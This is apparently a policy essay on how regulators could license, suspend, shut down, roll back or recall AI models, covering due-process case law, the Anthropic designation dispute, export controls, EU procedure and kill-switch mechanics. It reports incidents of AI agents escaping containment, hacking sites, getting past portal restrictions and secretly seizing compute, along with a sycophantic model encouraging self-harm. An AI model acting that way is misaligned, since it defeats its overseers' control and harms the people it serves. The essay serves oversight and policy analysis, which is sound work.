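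Finding the cause would often be harder with AI. A laboratory can identify a vaccine's strain of a virus in a patient, but investigators can rarely tell from malicious software which model helped write it. The developer of a hosted model may be able to check its records of what users asked, but the developer of an open-weight model has no records of what people do with their own copies.

Accelerated approval would also suit AI, because tests before release cannot show everything that users will do with a model. A license could allow a release based on those tests, on condition that the developer confirms within three months that its safeguards still work. Makena's history is a reason to fix the study's design and deadline in advance, and Pepaxto's is a reason to let the agency act if the developer fails to confirm its claims, even without proof of harm. The study would have to be much faster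 than a drug trial, because Makena's results took eight years and a developer may replace a leading model within months.

Voluntary withdrawals would probably be common in AI as well, since a developer may prefer withdrawing its model quietly to a public finding that the model is dangerous. They can save a lot of time, but the agency should get a fixed date and a promise the developer cannot take back, which the FDA lacked with Makena and Pepaxto. It should also keep the power to demand any unfinished safety studies, because the developer's next model may have the same fault.

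Drugs and AI models differ most in what happens to copies already supplied. When the FDA withdrew Makena's approval, it acknowledged that some of the drug had already been distributed. That supply was bound to run out as patients used their doses and the rest expired. Ending production therefore removes most drugs eventually, even if nobody returns them. Downloaded model weights do not run out or expire, and anyone who has them can make copies for everyone else.

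Pharmacists can compound a drug after its manufacturer has stopped making it, which is the closest that drugs come to the problem of downloaded model weights. But pharmacists need the ingredients and a state license, so regulators have some control over them. An AI regulator would have much less control over someone who had already downloaded a model's weights.

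## Deciding when the developer is heard: notice, hearings and review

An agency that wants to suspend a license can hear the developer before or after the suspension takes effect. A hearing beforehand can catch a mistake before it costs anyone money, but the model stays in use while the two sides argue. Suspending first stops the danger sooner, but the developer and its customers bear the cost of any mistake until somebody corrects it. The agency can also do both, for example by giving the developer a few hours to reply in writing before the suspension and a full hearing a few weeks later.

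The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from depriving any person, including a company, of liberty or property "without due process of law". This usually means that the government must explain its reasons and let the person answer them. Congress can give license holders more protection than this, but not less.

### When a license counts as property

The right to a hearing depends on having something that the Constitution protects. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the university did not owe him a hearing. His claim to the job had ended with the contract, and a property interest requires "a legitimate claim of entitlement", not just a hope of renewal.

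A license that is still in force usually meets that standard. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended an uninsured driver's license after an accident unless the driver put up money to cover the damage claimed. The driver, a clergyman who needed his car for work, wanted to show that the accident was not his fault, but Georgia would not consider this. The Court held that Georgia could not suspend his license without first holding a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that he was liable.

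Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply these cases to AI licensing. They think courts are unlikely to recognise a property interest in a model that does not exist yet, although a developer that had spent heavily preparing to train one might claim an entitlement. They therefore want the law to specify at what stage an entitlement begins. They also suggest that licenses should expire unless the holder renews them in time, so that the government never creates an indefinite entitlement. A developer whose license had expired would then be in much the same position as the teacher in *Roth*.

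Expiry dates may help less than this suggests. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, decided the same day as *Roth*, the Supreme Court allowed another teacher on a one-year contract to argue that his college had an unwritten practice of keeping long-serving staff. An AI agency that routinely renewed every license could create a similar expectation.

### How much of a hearing, and when

Courts decide what procedure the government owes by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh three things:

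- how important the private interest is
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help
- the government's interest, including the burden that extra safeguards would impose

In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because the decision relied mainly on medical reports, which he could answer in writing. The same reasoning could apply to AI disputes about test results, where a fast exchange of documents may catch more mistakes than a day of oral testimony.

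The case closest to an emergency suspension is *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which New York officials suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a test found a stimulant in one of his horses. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension without a prior hearing, because the test gave officials good grounds to suspect him and the state had a strong interest in honest racing. But state law set no deadline for the later hearing and gave officials up to 30 days after it to decide, so the trainer could have served his whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court held that this violated due process, because the state had no good reason to delay the hearing once the suspension had begun.

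### Written notice and a chance to comply

Congress added another protection in 5 U.S.C. 558(c), part of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts that may justify doing so. The holder must also have a chance to show that it complies with the law, or to start complying.

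This second chance makes sense for faults that a developer can fix. If an agency found that a model's filters missed a type of dangerous request, the developer might be able to train a better filter within weeks and keep its license.

The agency can skip these steps if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Deliberately hiding a failed safety test would probably fall under the first exception, and a jailbreak that gave attackers a serious new ability could fall under the second. Neither exception removes the constitutional right to a hearing, so an agency that skips the notice would still have to give the developer a prompt hearing afterwards.

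The section also limits what Congress could achieve with expiring licenses. If a holder applies for renewal on time, its old license for a continuing activity stays in force until the agency makes a final decision, so the agency could not let the license run out by leaving the application unanswered. For Mark and Scher's suggestion to work as they intend, Congress would have to exempt AI licenses from this rule or require the agency to decide before the expiry date.

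### Weighing an AI suspension

Suppose the developer with 1,000 API customers has filed a required safety report two months late. It would lose revenue and perhaps customers from the suspension, while waiting a few weeks for a hearing would put nobody in much danger. A court applying *Mathews* would almost certainly expect the agency to hear the developer first.

Now suppose government testers report that a new jailbreak gets the model to give detailed help with making a pathogen. The government's interest is far stronger, and every day of delay gives someone another chance to use the technique. But there is also a considerable risk that the testers have misjudged whether the answers are accurate, or whether the same information is already in textbooks. Showing the developer the prompts and answers would take the agency little effort, and the developer's engineers could look for errors within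 hours, while a full hearing could take weeks. The agency would do best to give the developer a short time to reply, order a suspension if the reply doesn't resolve the problem, and then hold a prompt hearing.

The hearing also has to address whatever the law makes relevant. Mark and Scher read *Bell* as suggesting that a developer might be entitled to a finding on its level of fault before it loses its license. That would be true if the statute punished carelessness. If the statute allowed suspension for danger alone, as the nuclear rules do, the developer's fault would matter much less, and the hearing should focus on what the model can do.

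### The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic

Courts have recently considered how much notice the government owes an American AI developer, in a dispute about government contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to let the Defense Department (now called the Department of War) use its models for any lawful purpose. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use emergency production powers to make it supply the models without restrictions.

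Anthropic kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation. He barred military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, but required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. The formal letter arrived on March 4, took effect at once and gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal.

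The phase-out weakens the argument for acting without notice. A department that can safely use a model for six more months can usually spare a week to hear from the developer. It might still urgently need to stop new purchases, and allow the phase-out only because existing systems take time to replace. But on March 4 a department official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which does not suggest an emergency.

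Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The company filed both cases on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin (2026) temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 but left the department free to switch suppliers lawfully. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including due process. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company and misused the first statute.

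Lin applied the *Mathews* test. She accepted that Anthropic's reputation and national security were both weighty interests, so the decision depended largely on the risk of error. The department's fear that Anthropic could shut off its models mid-operation was unfounded, and the company could have explained why if asked before the designation. Lin also found no urgency, because the department decides when to install each new Claude model and so had time to hear Anthropic's answer to any concerns about future versions.

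She relied heavily on a ruling that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had issued nine days earlier. The Defense Department had put Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, on a public list of Chinese military companies. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the department should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let the company reply before listing it. The government can postpone this step only if it shows a "particularized" need, and a general appeal to national security is not enough.

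The department argued that a warning might help companies hide their links to foreign governments. Garcia found this unconvincing for a publicly traded company that was already on the list. The department also argued that the mistake was harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. The court rejected this too, since nobody could know what Hesai would have said if it had seen the department's evidence in time.

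Neither company needed a license to make these claims. The government had damaged their reputations and excluded them from contracts that other companies could seek, and the courts treated that combination as a loss of liberty. If a government publicly declares an AI developer dangerous and bars it from a market, the developer might therefore have a right to be heard even without a licensing system.

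In Anthropic's second case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court described Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, an agency normally has to complete several steps, including notice, before it excludes a supplier, but it can act sooner for an urgent national security reason. An excluded company then has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

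On September 25, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had not exceeded any statutory or constitutional limit. It also held that a company can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that what matters is what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate and deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warns that ordinary contract terms could now get a supplier excluded.

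The majority's reading would also make a hearing less useful. If motive is irrelevant, a developer that openly enforces the contract terms the department objects to has few facts left to dispute.

The California ruling does not lift the exclusion under the second statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

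### Are due process concerns negligible?

Mark and Scher call due process concerns about AI licensing "negligible" in their summary, but their detailed analysis is more cautious. They accept that a court may require a hearing before the government ends a license, and that the government would need evidence of an approaching emergency to skip it.

They point out that the Supreme Court has let officials seize diseased food without a hearing, and argue that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous. But the size of the danger is only part of the test. In the food case, Chicago officials believed that poultry in a warehouse had already rotted and wanted to destroy it before anyone could eat it. An inspector can recognise rotten poultry fairly easily, but a regulator and a developer may disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous at all, so hearing from the developer is more valuable.

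A suspension could also do lasting damage. Anthropic estimated that the actions against it would have cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Customers who switch to a competitor may not return. A six-month wait for a hearing could keep a leading model suspended for most of its useful life. *Barchi* required a prompt hearing for a suspension of just 15 days.

Mark and Scher are probably right that a licensing law could survive a due process challenge if it provided notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. But due process is still a serious concern for any particular suspension. The D.C. Circuit's rulings show that a court may defer heavily to the government on national security, but an agency that skips notice without recording a specific reason takes an avoidable risk.

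### How export controls escape most of these rules

A developer has much less protection against export controls, which the Commerce Department used to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers section 558, so the department does not owe a license holder written notice or a chance to comply. It also covers the provisions on court review, so a company cannot argue that the decision was arbitrary or lacked evidence, which is the most common argument against a federal agency.

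The Commerce Department's rules let companies appeal many decisions to the under secretary in charge of export controls, but the decision stays in effect during the appeal unless the under secretary agrees to pause it. If Anthropic had appealed in June, it would have been asking the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, to overrule a letter from his boss, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

A company can still ask a court to find that the department plainly exceeded its powers, but this is very hard to prove. In 2022, the D.C. Circuit considered such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on a trade blacklist, and refused to block the listing. A developer could also bring constitutional claims, but it would struggle to show that it had lost property, because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. It would have a better argument against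 the part of the June order that covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

The Act requires a formal hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty. A developer that ignored the June letter and faced a fine therefore had a stronger right to a hearing than one that obeyed it, but would also have risked criminal prosecution.

The department could offer more protection than the Act requires. Just Security called for it to publish guidance on the threat it was addressing, the steps that would resolve that threat and whether other models might have the same problem. This would have given Anthropic something specific to respond to and warned its competitors.

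### What the EU guarantees, and what it leaves out

The European Union gives developers detailed rights before it fines them. *Article 101* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission's implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to submit a written answer of up to 50 pages, plus supporting documents. The provider can also see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. A small group of its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see most of the file without redactions, but they cannot share the contents with the provider. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

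These rules do not cover interim measures, such as an order keeping a model off the market, because the Commission imposes those before it opens proceedings.

| Protection | Before a fine | Interim measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary findings | Required | Not required |
| Time to respond in writing | At least 21 days | No period in the implementing regulation |
| Access to the file | After the preliminary findings | None at this stage |
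| Court review | The court can cancel or change the fine | The court can annul the measure |

The most serious gap is that the regulation forbids access to the file before the preliminary findings, so a developer might have to challenge a ban without seeing all the evidence for it. A 21-day wait would defeat the purpose of an emergency measure, but the Commission could give the developer its main evidence on the day it issues the order.

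Article 94 of the AI Act gives developers the hearing rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, which covers many kinds of products. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Since interim measures require urgency, the developer would probably be heard afterwards. It could also ask the EU courts to suspend the ban while they considered the case, but filing a challenge would not suspend it automatically.

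Promising a hearing "as soon as possible" protects the developer less than setting a fixed date. The New York racing law failed in *Barchi* partly because it set no deadline for the hearing.

### A sequence for an emergency suspension

Congress could write firmer deadlines into an AI licensing law. The sequence below is for a hosted model.

| Time | Step | Reason for the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours before the order | The agency describes the suspected danger and invites the developer to reply or pause the model | Engineers can often spot a basic technical mistake in an afternoon |
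| Order takes effect | The agency states the facts, the scope of the suspension and why a milder measure would not work | The developer needs to know at once what to switch off and what to contest |
| Within 24 hours | The agency hands over its test results, with any classified parts going only to cleared lawyers and experts | The developer cannot rebut or fix a problem that it cannot reproduce |
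| Day 4 | The developer files its response and any proposed fix | Three days is enough to rerun a small set of tests |
| Day 7 | An official who had no part in the order decides whether it should stay in force, with the burden of proof on the agency | Both sides will have test results by then, and a longer wait would cost the developer more customers |
| Day 14 | A designated court rules on any request to lift the order | The agency's file will be ready, so the court can move faster than the 17 days Lin took in March |
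| Day 30 | The agency finishes a full hearing and issues its decision, or the order lapses | A longer suspension could use up much of the model's commercial life |

The agency should be able to skip the six-hour warning if it records a specific reason why the warning would cause harm. For example, an employee under suspicion might use the time to copy the weights. If the weights are downloadable, a warning could set off a rush to download them.

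Some investigations will take longer than 30 days, so the agency could ask the court for one 30-day extension. It would have to show what work remained and why the model could not return with restrictions in the meantime. A single court should hear every challenge to the suspension. Anthropic's two cases against the supply-chain designation took 171 and 200 days to reach their main rulings, and the courts came to opposite results.

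## Switching off or rolling back a model its developer hosts

A model hosted by its developer is the easiest kind to stop, but switching it off still takes several steps. An order that covers only some of those steps can leave the model running somewhere.

### What happens when access ends

When a customer's software calls a model through an API, it sends an access key, the text to process and an identifier (a short name for one version of the model). A server checks the key and passes the request to machines that hold that version's weights. Those machines produce the answer a few characters at a time.

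The developer would normally start by disabling the model's identifier. New requests then get an error, or go to a substitute model if the developer has set one up. The developer can let requests already in progress finish or cut them off.

Longer jobs take extra steps to stop. Some customers submit thousands of requests at once and collect the answers hours later, so the developer also has to clear the queue. An agent may work for days, but it calls the model repeatedly, so it can't plan its next step once a call fails. Commands it has already given may keep running on other computers, and somebody has to find and stop those separately. Finally, the developer clears the weights from the memory of the machines that ran the model, usually keeping a copy in storage.

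OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that does part of this for the company's own research. The system tracks every job that runs a model on OpenAI's research computers, including jobs that train or test one. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how the system stops a job. Software that monitors the models sends Control Room the job's ID, and Control Room marks the job as ended. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software running the model checks the job's permission and refuses. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores the results of earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

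The check works even if researchers don't build a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the system is working again. Engineers call this "failing closed". It suits research, where a false alarm mainly results in lost work. It would be a harder choice for a model that a hospital relies on, since a fault in the off switch would cut off the hospital's access to the model.

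OpenAI has a separate process for taking down models that serve customers, so the 35-second figure does not apply to a public shutdown. Anthropic took more than four hours to shut down Fable 5 after the government's letter arrived in June, though it probably spent part of that time working out what the letter required.

Each cloud partner that runs its own copy must take the same steps in every region where it offers the model. In a private installation like the Defense Department's, the developer may have to rely on the customer to take them.

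### What an order has to name

An order that identifies a model by one product name may not cover the same weights under another name. For example, an order against Fable 5 alone would have left Mythos 5 running on the same underlying model. An agency might want that result, but it should choose it deliberately.

| Route | How it could stay open | What the order could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Other products using the same weights | The order names one product | Every product that uses the weights, apart from any the agency chooses to spare |
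| Fine-tuned versions | Each has its own identifier | All versions that anyone has tuned from the named weights |
| Cloud partners | The order binds only the developer | Each partner by name, if the law allows it |
| Private installations | The developer cannot reach them | The customer or contractor that runs each one, if the law allows it |
| Queued jobs and agents | The developer blocks only new jobs | A time by which every running job must end |
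| Use by the developer's staff | The order covers only customers | All internal use, apart from listed repair and testing work |
| Further training | The order covers only supply | Whether training can continue |

The developer knows these routes far better than the agency does. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep records of who can use a model and how, which other parties have full access to it, and where it runs. An agency could make these records a license condition, to avoid having to ask for them in the first hours of an emergency.

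Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's current practice. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's staff try out a new model in their ordinary work before its release. At that stage the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. An order that cut off only customers could leave the model with all of that access.

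A ban on all internal use could prevent engineers from repairing a model, because they usually have to run it to do so. The June order had this effect on Anthropic's foreign staff. An agency could instead let named employees run the model in an isolated environment and require them to record what they do.

Whether to stop training is also a separate decision. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights based on the results. A ban on running the model would therefore also stop this kind of training, but people could still use the model if only training were banned.

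### Measures short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 list still provides useful terms for milder measures. They suggest output filters for dangerous biological or chemical designs, and frequency limits for harms that depend on volume, such as misinformation. The table lists their five categories and applies the same reasoning to the rest.

| Measure | Example | Risk it suits | Main weakness |
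|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block known attackers, or serve only approved customers | Misuse by people the developer can identify | Attackers may use someone else's account |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Harm that depends on volume | A single answer may be enough to do damage |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, or stop customers fine-tuning the model | A narrow type of dangerous answer | Filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones |
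| Limits on uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or disconnect the model from other software | Mistakes in places where they could cost lives | The developer has to know what its customers are doing |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market | Severe danger that milder measures cannot contain | Every customer loses the model |

Developers can also combine these measures. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' imaginary cases, a company raises its hourly limit, making it practical to build agents on its model. Political groups then use such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services. It raises the limit again several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions.

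In another case, a new way of manipulating a company's model gets it to give out instructions for making a dangerous virus, and the company's filters can't keep up. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but attackers could break into their accounts, so it removes the model completely. An agency that lets some customers keep a model should ask how well they protect their logins.

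Developers already use lists of approved customers in normal business. OpenAI offers stronger abilities to vetted security experts through its Daybreak programme and to vetted life scientists through its Rosalind programme. If a danger appeared in the public version of a model, an agency could use such a list to identify customers who might safely keep using the model.

O'Brien and colleagues' shutdown category includes market removal, destruction, cutting power to the machines that run the model, and a ban on re-releasing it until independent reviewers approve. Cutting power is the crudest option because it could also stop other models on the same machines.

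### From preparation to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues borrow four stages from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

To prepare, the developer decides which findings will trigger which measures, who can order them and what customers will use instead. The framework cites the cord in Toyota's factories that let any worker stop the production line. It also gives the example of a model that begins to misbehave at night, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team consults the emergency plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them. An agency could require every developer to have someone with this authority on duty at all hours, which would also give officials someone to call.

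Developers can also prepare through their contracts, many of which guarantee business customers that a service will be available for a minimum share of the time. O'Brien and colleagues recommend making exceptions to these guarantees for emergencies, so that a developer is under less pressure to bring back a dangerous model.

Monitoring should catch problems without producing so many false alarms that staff start to ignore alerts. One solution is to apply mild measures, such as filtering, on weak evidence and require much stronger evidence for a shutdown. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. TechSpot (2026) reports estimates that OpenAI's new system adds roughly 20% to what is needed to run the models it monitors.

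When carrying out its response, the developer first contains the damage and then fixes the cause. For example, if a user is designing a pathogen with the model's help, the developer can close the account to contain the damage, then retrain the model to refuse such requests. Closing the account won't contain the damage if the user has already circulated the design, but retraining can still stop the next person.

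Recovery is the stage most like lifting a suspension. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a model returns to service, ideally by outsiders as well. They want a very high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recovery of this kind that year with a model that could work alone for long periods. Limited use by staff revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that can pause a session. When it then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious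 circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

An agency could ask for the same exercise before it lifts a suspension. But OpenAI chose the situations and graded the results itself. It had also built the safeguards with those failures in mind, so an agency should add situations the developer has not seen.

### When an earlier version is safe to bring back

The best-known rollback of a hosted model is that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI released an update in April 2025, and outside evaluators then found that the model was excessively sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily) and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to a previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people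 were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

The case also shows why a developer should keep testing a model after release, and why outsiders need a way to report what they find. Sycophancy is hard to spot from a single answer, because a reply that sounds supportive in one conversation may be dangerous in another. Users who like being agreed with also have little reason to complain.

Rollback works well when the update introduced the fault. It fails when the earlier version has the same fault, which can happen if both versions learned it from the same training data or if someone finds a new technique that works on both. For example, even Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstration code from the jailbreak behind the June order. If the danger was that code, going back to an older Claude model would not have removed it, but a rollback might have helped if the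 danger was what the newer model could do beyond that code.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore also allow for removing earlier versions whose safety is unclear. In their overnight case, the company finds that its model has secretly taken over computing power meant for other users. The company shuts the model down and does not restore any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

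The basic check is whether the earlier version passes the test that exposed the fault. This may take only hours if the test is simple, but much longer if the fault appears only after an agent has worked for days. Engineers should also check for faults that later updates fixed, because a rollback can bring them back, especially if the newer version came with better filters that don't work with the older one.

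If the fault is in the filters, replacing the weights may not help. The developer has to repair the filters or limit access until it can.

A developer also needs enough chips to run the earlier version for all its customers. An agency could require developers to keep ready the last version that passed its tests, and to practise switching to it. That would cost money, but it would let the agency remove a faulty version without cutting customers off.

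### Voluntary pauses and the speed of a halt

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause came after its agent escaped and hacked Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company responded in August by pausing advanced training work and moving resources to safety. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest model intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

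The second pause followed another escape. On September 20, a research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), an alert went out within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

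OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. During the pause, which lasted until October 1, the company investigated and added blocks in two independent layers. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped and planned a new training run instead.

The 35-second limit on Control Room runs from the moment the system receives an instruction to stop. In the September incident, detection took at most 15 minutes, and nearly all the delay came between the employee's acknowledgement and the manual stop. A faster halt would have helped only if the system had received the instruction. A license condition on stopping times should therefore count from the first alert and require regular drills that include the people who decide whether to stop the model.

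OpenAI now runs its frontier training without internet access and monitors all use of its frontier models in research. If a model reaches the internet, the system should alert security staff and stop the job automatically. The company also has its strongest models work together to look for weaknesses in the containment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

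Other developers have made related promises that are harder to compare. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a company expects to need stronger safeguards. A company can use a threshold to decide when to act, but having one does not establish how quickly the company could stop a model.

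In August, Anthropic took a different view from OpenAI. It argued in a 186-page risk report that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is reasonable if the company can tell promptly when the safeguards fail. The September escape showed that one part of a safety system can work while the next part fails.

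OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer who wants to continue a run, when today it usually falls on whoever wants to stop one. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make its safety arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

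A company can also revise a voluntary promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company's separate Preparedness Framework, which it will keep developing, covers practices that go beyond current law. An agency that wants to rely on a particular safeguard would need to write it into a license.

### How to check that a model is off

Anyone with an account can test whether a model still responds, as Willison did for Fable 5 in June. An agency could run similar checks through the developer and every cloud partner, in several countries, and repeat them for weeks. An error shows only that one account can no longer reach the model by one route, and staff or private customers may still be using it.

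A developer might also leave the same weights running under another name, perhaps by mistake. Testers could save the model's answers to a large set of questions before the shutdown and compare them with answers from the developer's other models. Models often answer the same question differently on different tries, so even a close match would only justify further inspection.

Inspectors inside the company could examine the list of active jobs and the records of which weights each machine has loaded. A system like Control Room would help because it puts research jobs in one place. But the developer controls those records, so inspectors should compare them with records it can't easily change, such as a cloud partner's own logs. The European Commission would need to show that its power to inspect a model's hosting infrastructure during an evaluation covers checking a shutdown.

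When a company pauses voluntarily, outsiders mostly have to trust it. TechSpot noted that OpenAI did not say when its August slowdown had begun or when it would return to a normal pace. OpenAI gave much more detail about September in a published incident report. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* commits OpenAI to investigating and disclosing such incidents, and any employee can propose one for publication. If staff disagree about publishing, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

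Voluntary disclosure can also come late. In June, one of OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but the authorities were not told until September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

Outside investigators can make a company's account more credible. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own reports on the July escape. An agency could appoint similar investigators to confirm a shutdown and give them access to the job records and the partners' systems. They could not prove that nobody had kept a hidden copy, so the agency should also require a senior executive to sign a statement listing every known copy and who controls it.

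## Recalling a model whose weights have been published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". An agency could order a known holder to delete a copy, but it would not know who most holders are.

Copies can also spread faster than an agency can act. The model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, or about 100,000 a day, so an order that took ten days to prepare would have come after another million. Downloads are only a rough guide to the number of users, because many are probably the same companies' servers fetching the files again, and one person who downloads a model can share it with thousands of others.

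An order can still make a published model harder to find and run, and several removals since 2023 give some idea of how much harder.

### Three models that disappeared from their original pages

In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA. Someone soon posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the weights became easy to get through several torrents, according to CyberScoop. Torrents let people copy a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down.

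On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project for downloading the weights. Meta alleged that most copies of the project also infringed its rights, so GitHub removed the whole network of 403 projects. The notice did not affect the torrents. In June, two US senators complained that the leak had made LLaMA "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

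Meta's legal basis was also open to dispute. On March 31, someone filed a counter-notice denying that the removed material infringed any copyright (GitHub, 2023). An algorithm produces a model's weights, so it is unclear whether copyright protects them. A licensing law could avoid this problem by making it unlawful to distribute a recalled model, whoever owns the rights.

The second model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is an image generator that Runway released in 2022. Its training data included hundreds of images of child sexual abuse, and offenders were using the model to make more. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory urged legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, according to Fortune (2023).

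The model stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people downloaded it more than 6 million times in the month before it disappeared. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model, and the uploader of *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* on Hugging Face wrote that Runway had taken the page down. Civitai, another hosting site, kept the model and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

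By September 7, 2024, a volunteer had put the model back on Hugging Face under a new name. An early copy of Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page shows 3.77 million downloads, and a later copy shows 2.36 million. The count fell because it covers only recent downloads. If it covers about a month, the re-upload was getting roughly 60% of the original page's traffic at first and 40% later. Some of that decline may have happened anyway, because newer image generators had overtaken the model.

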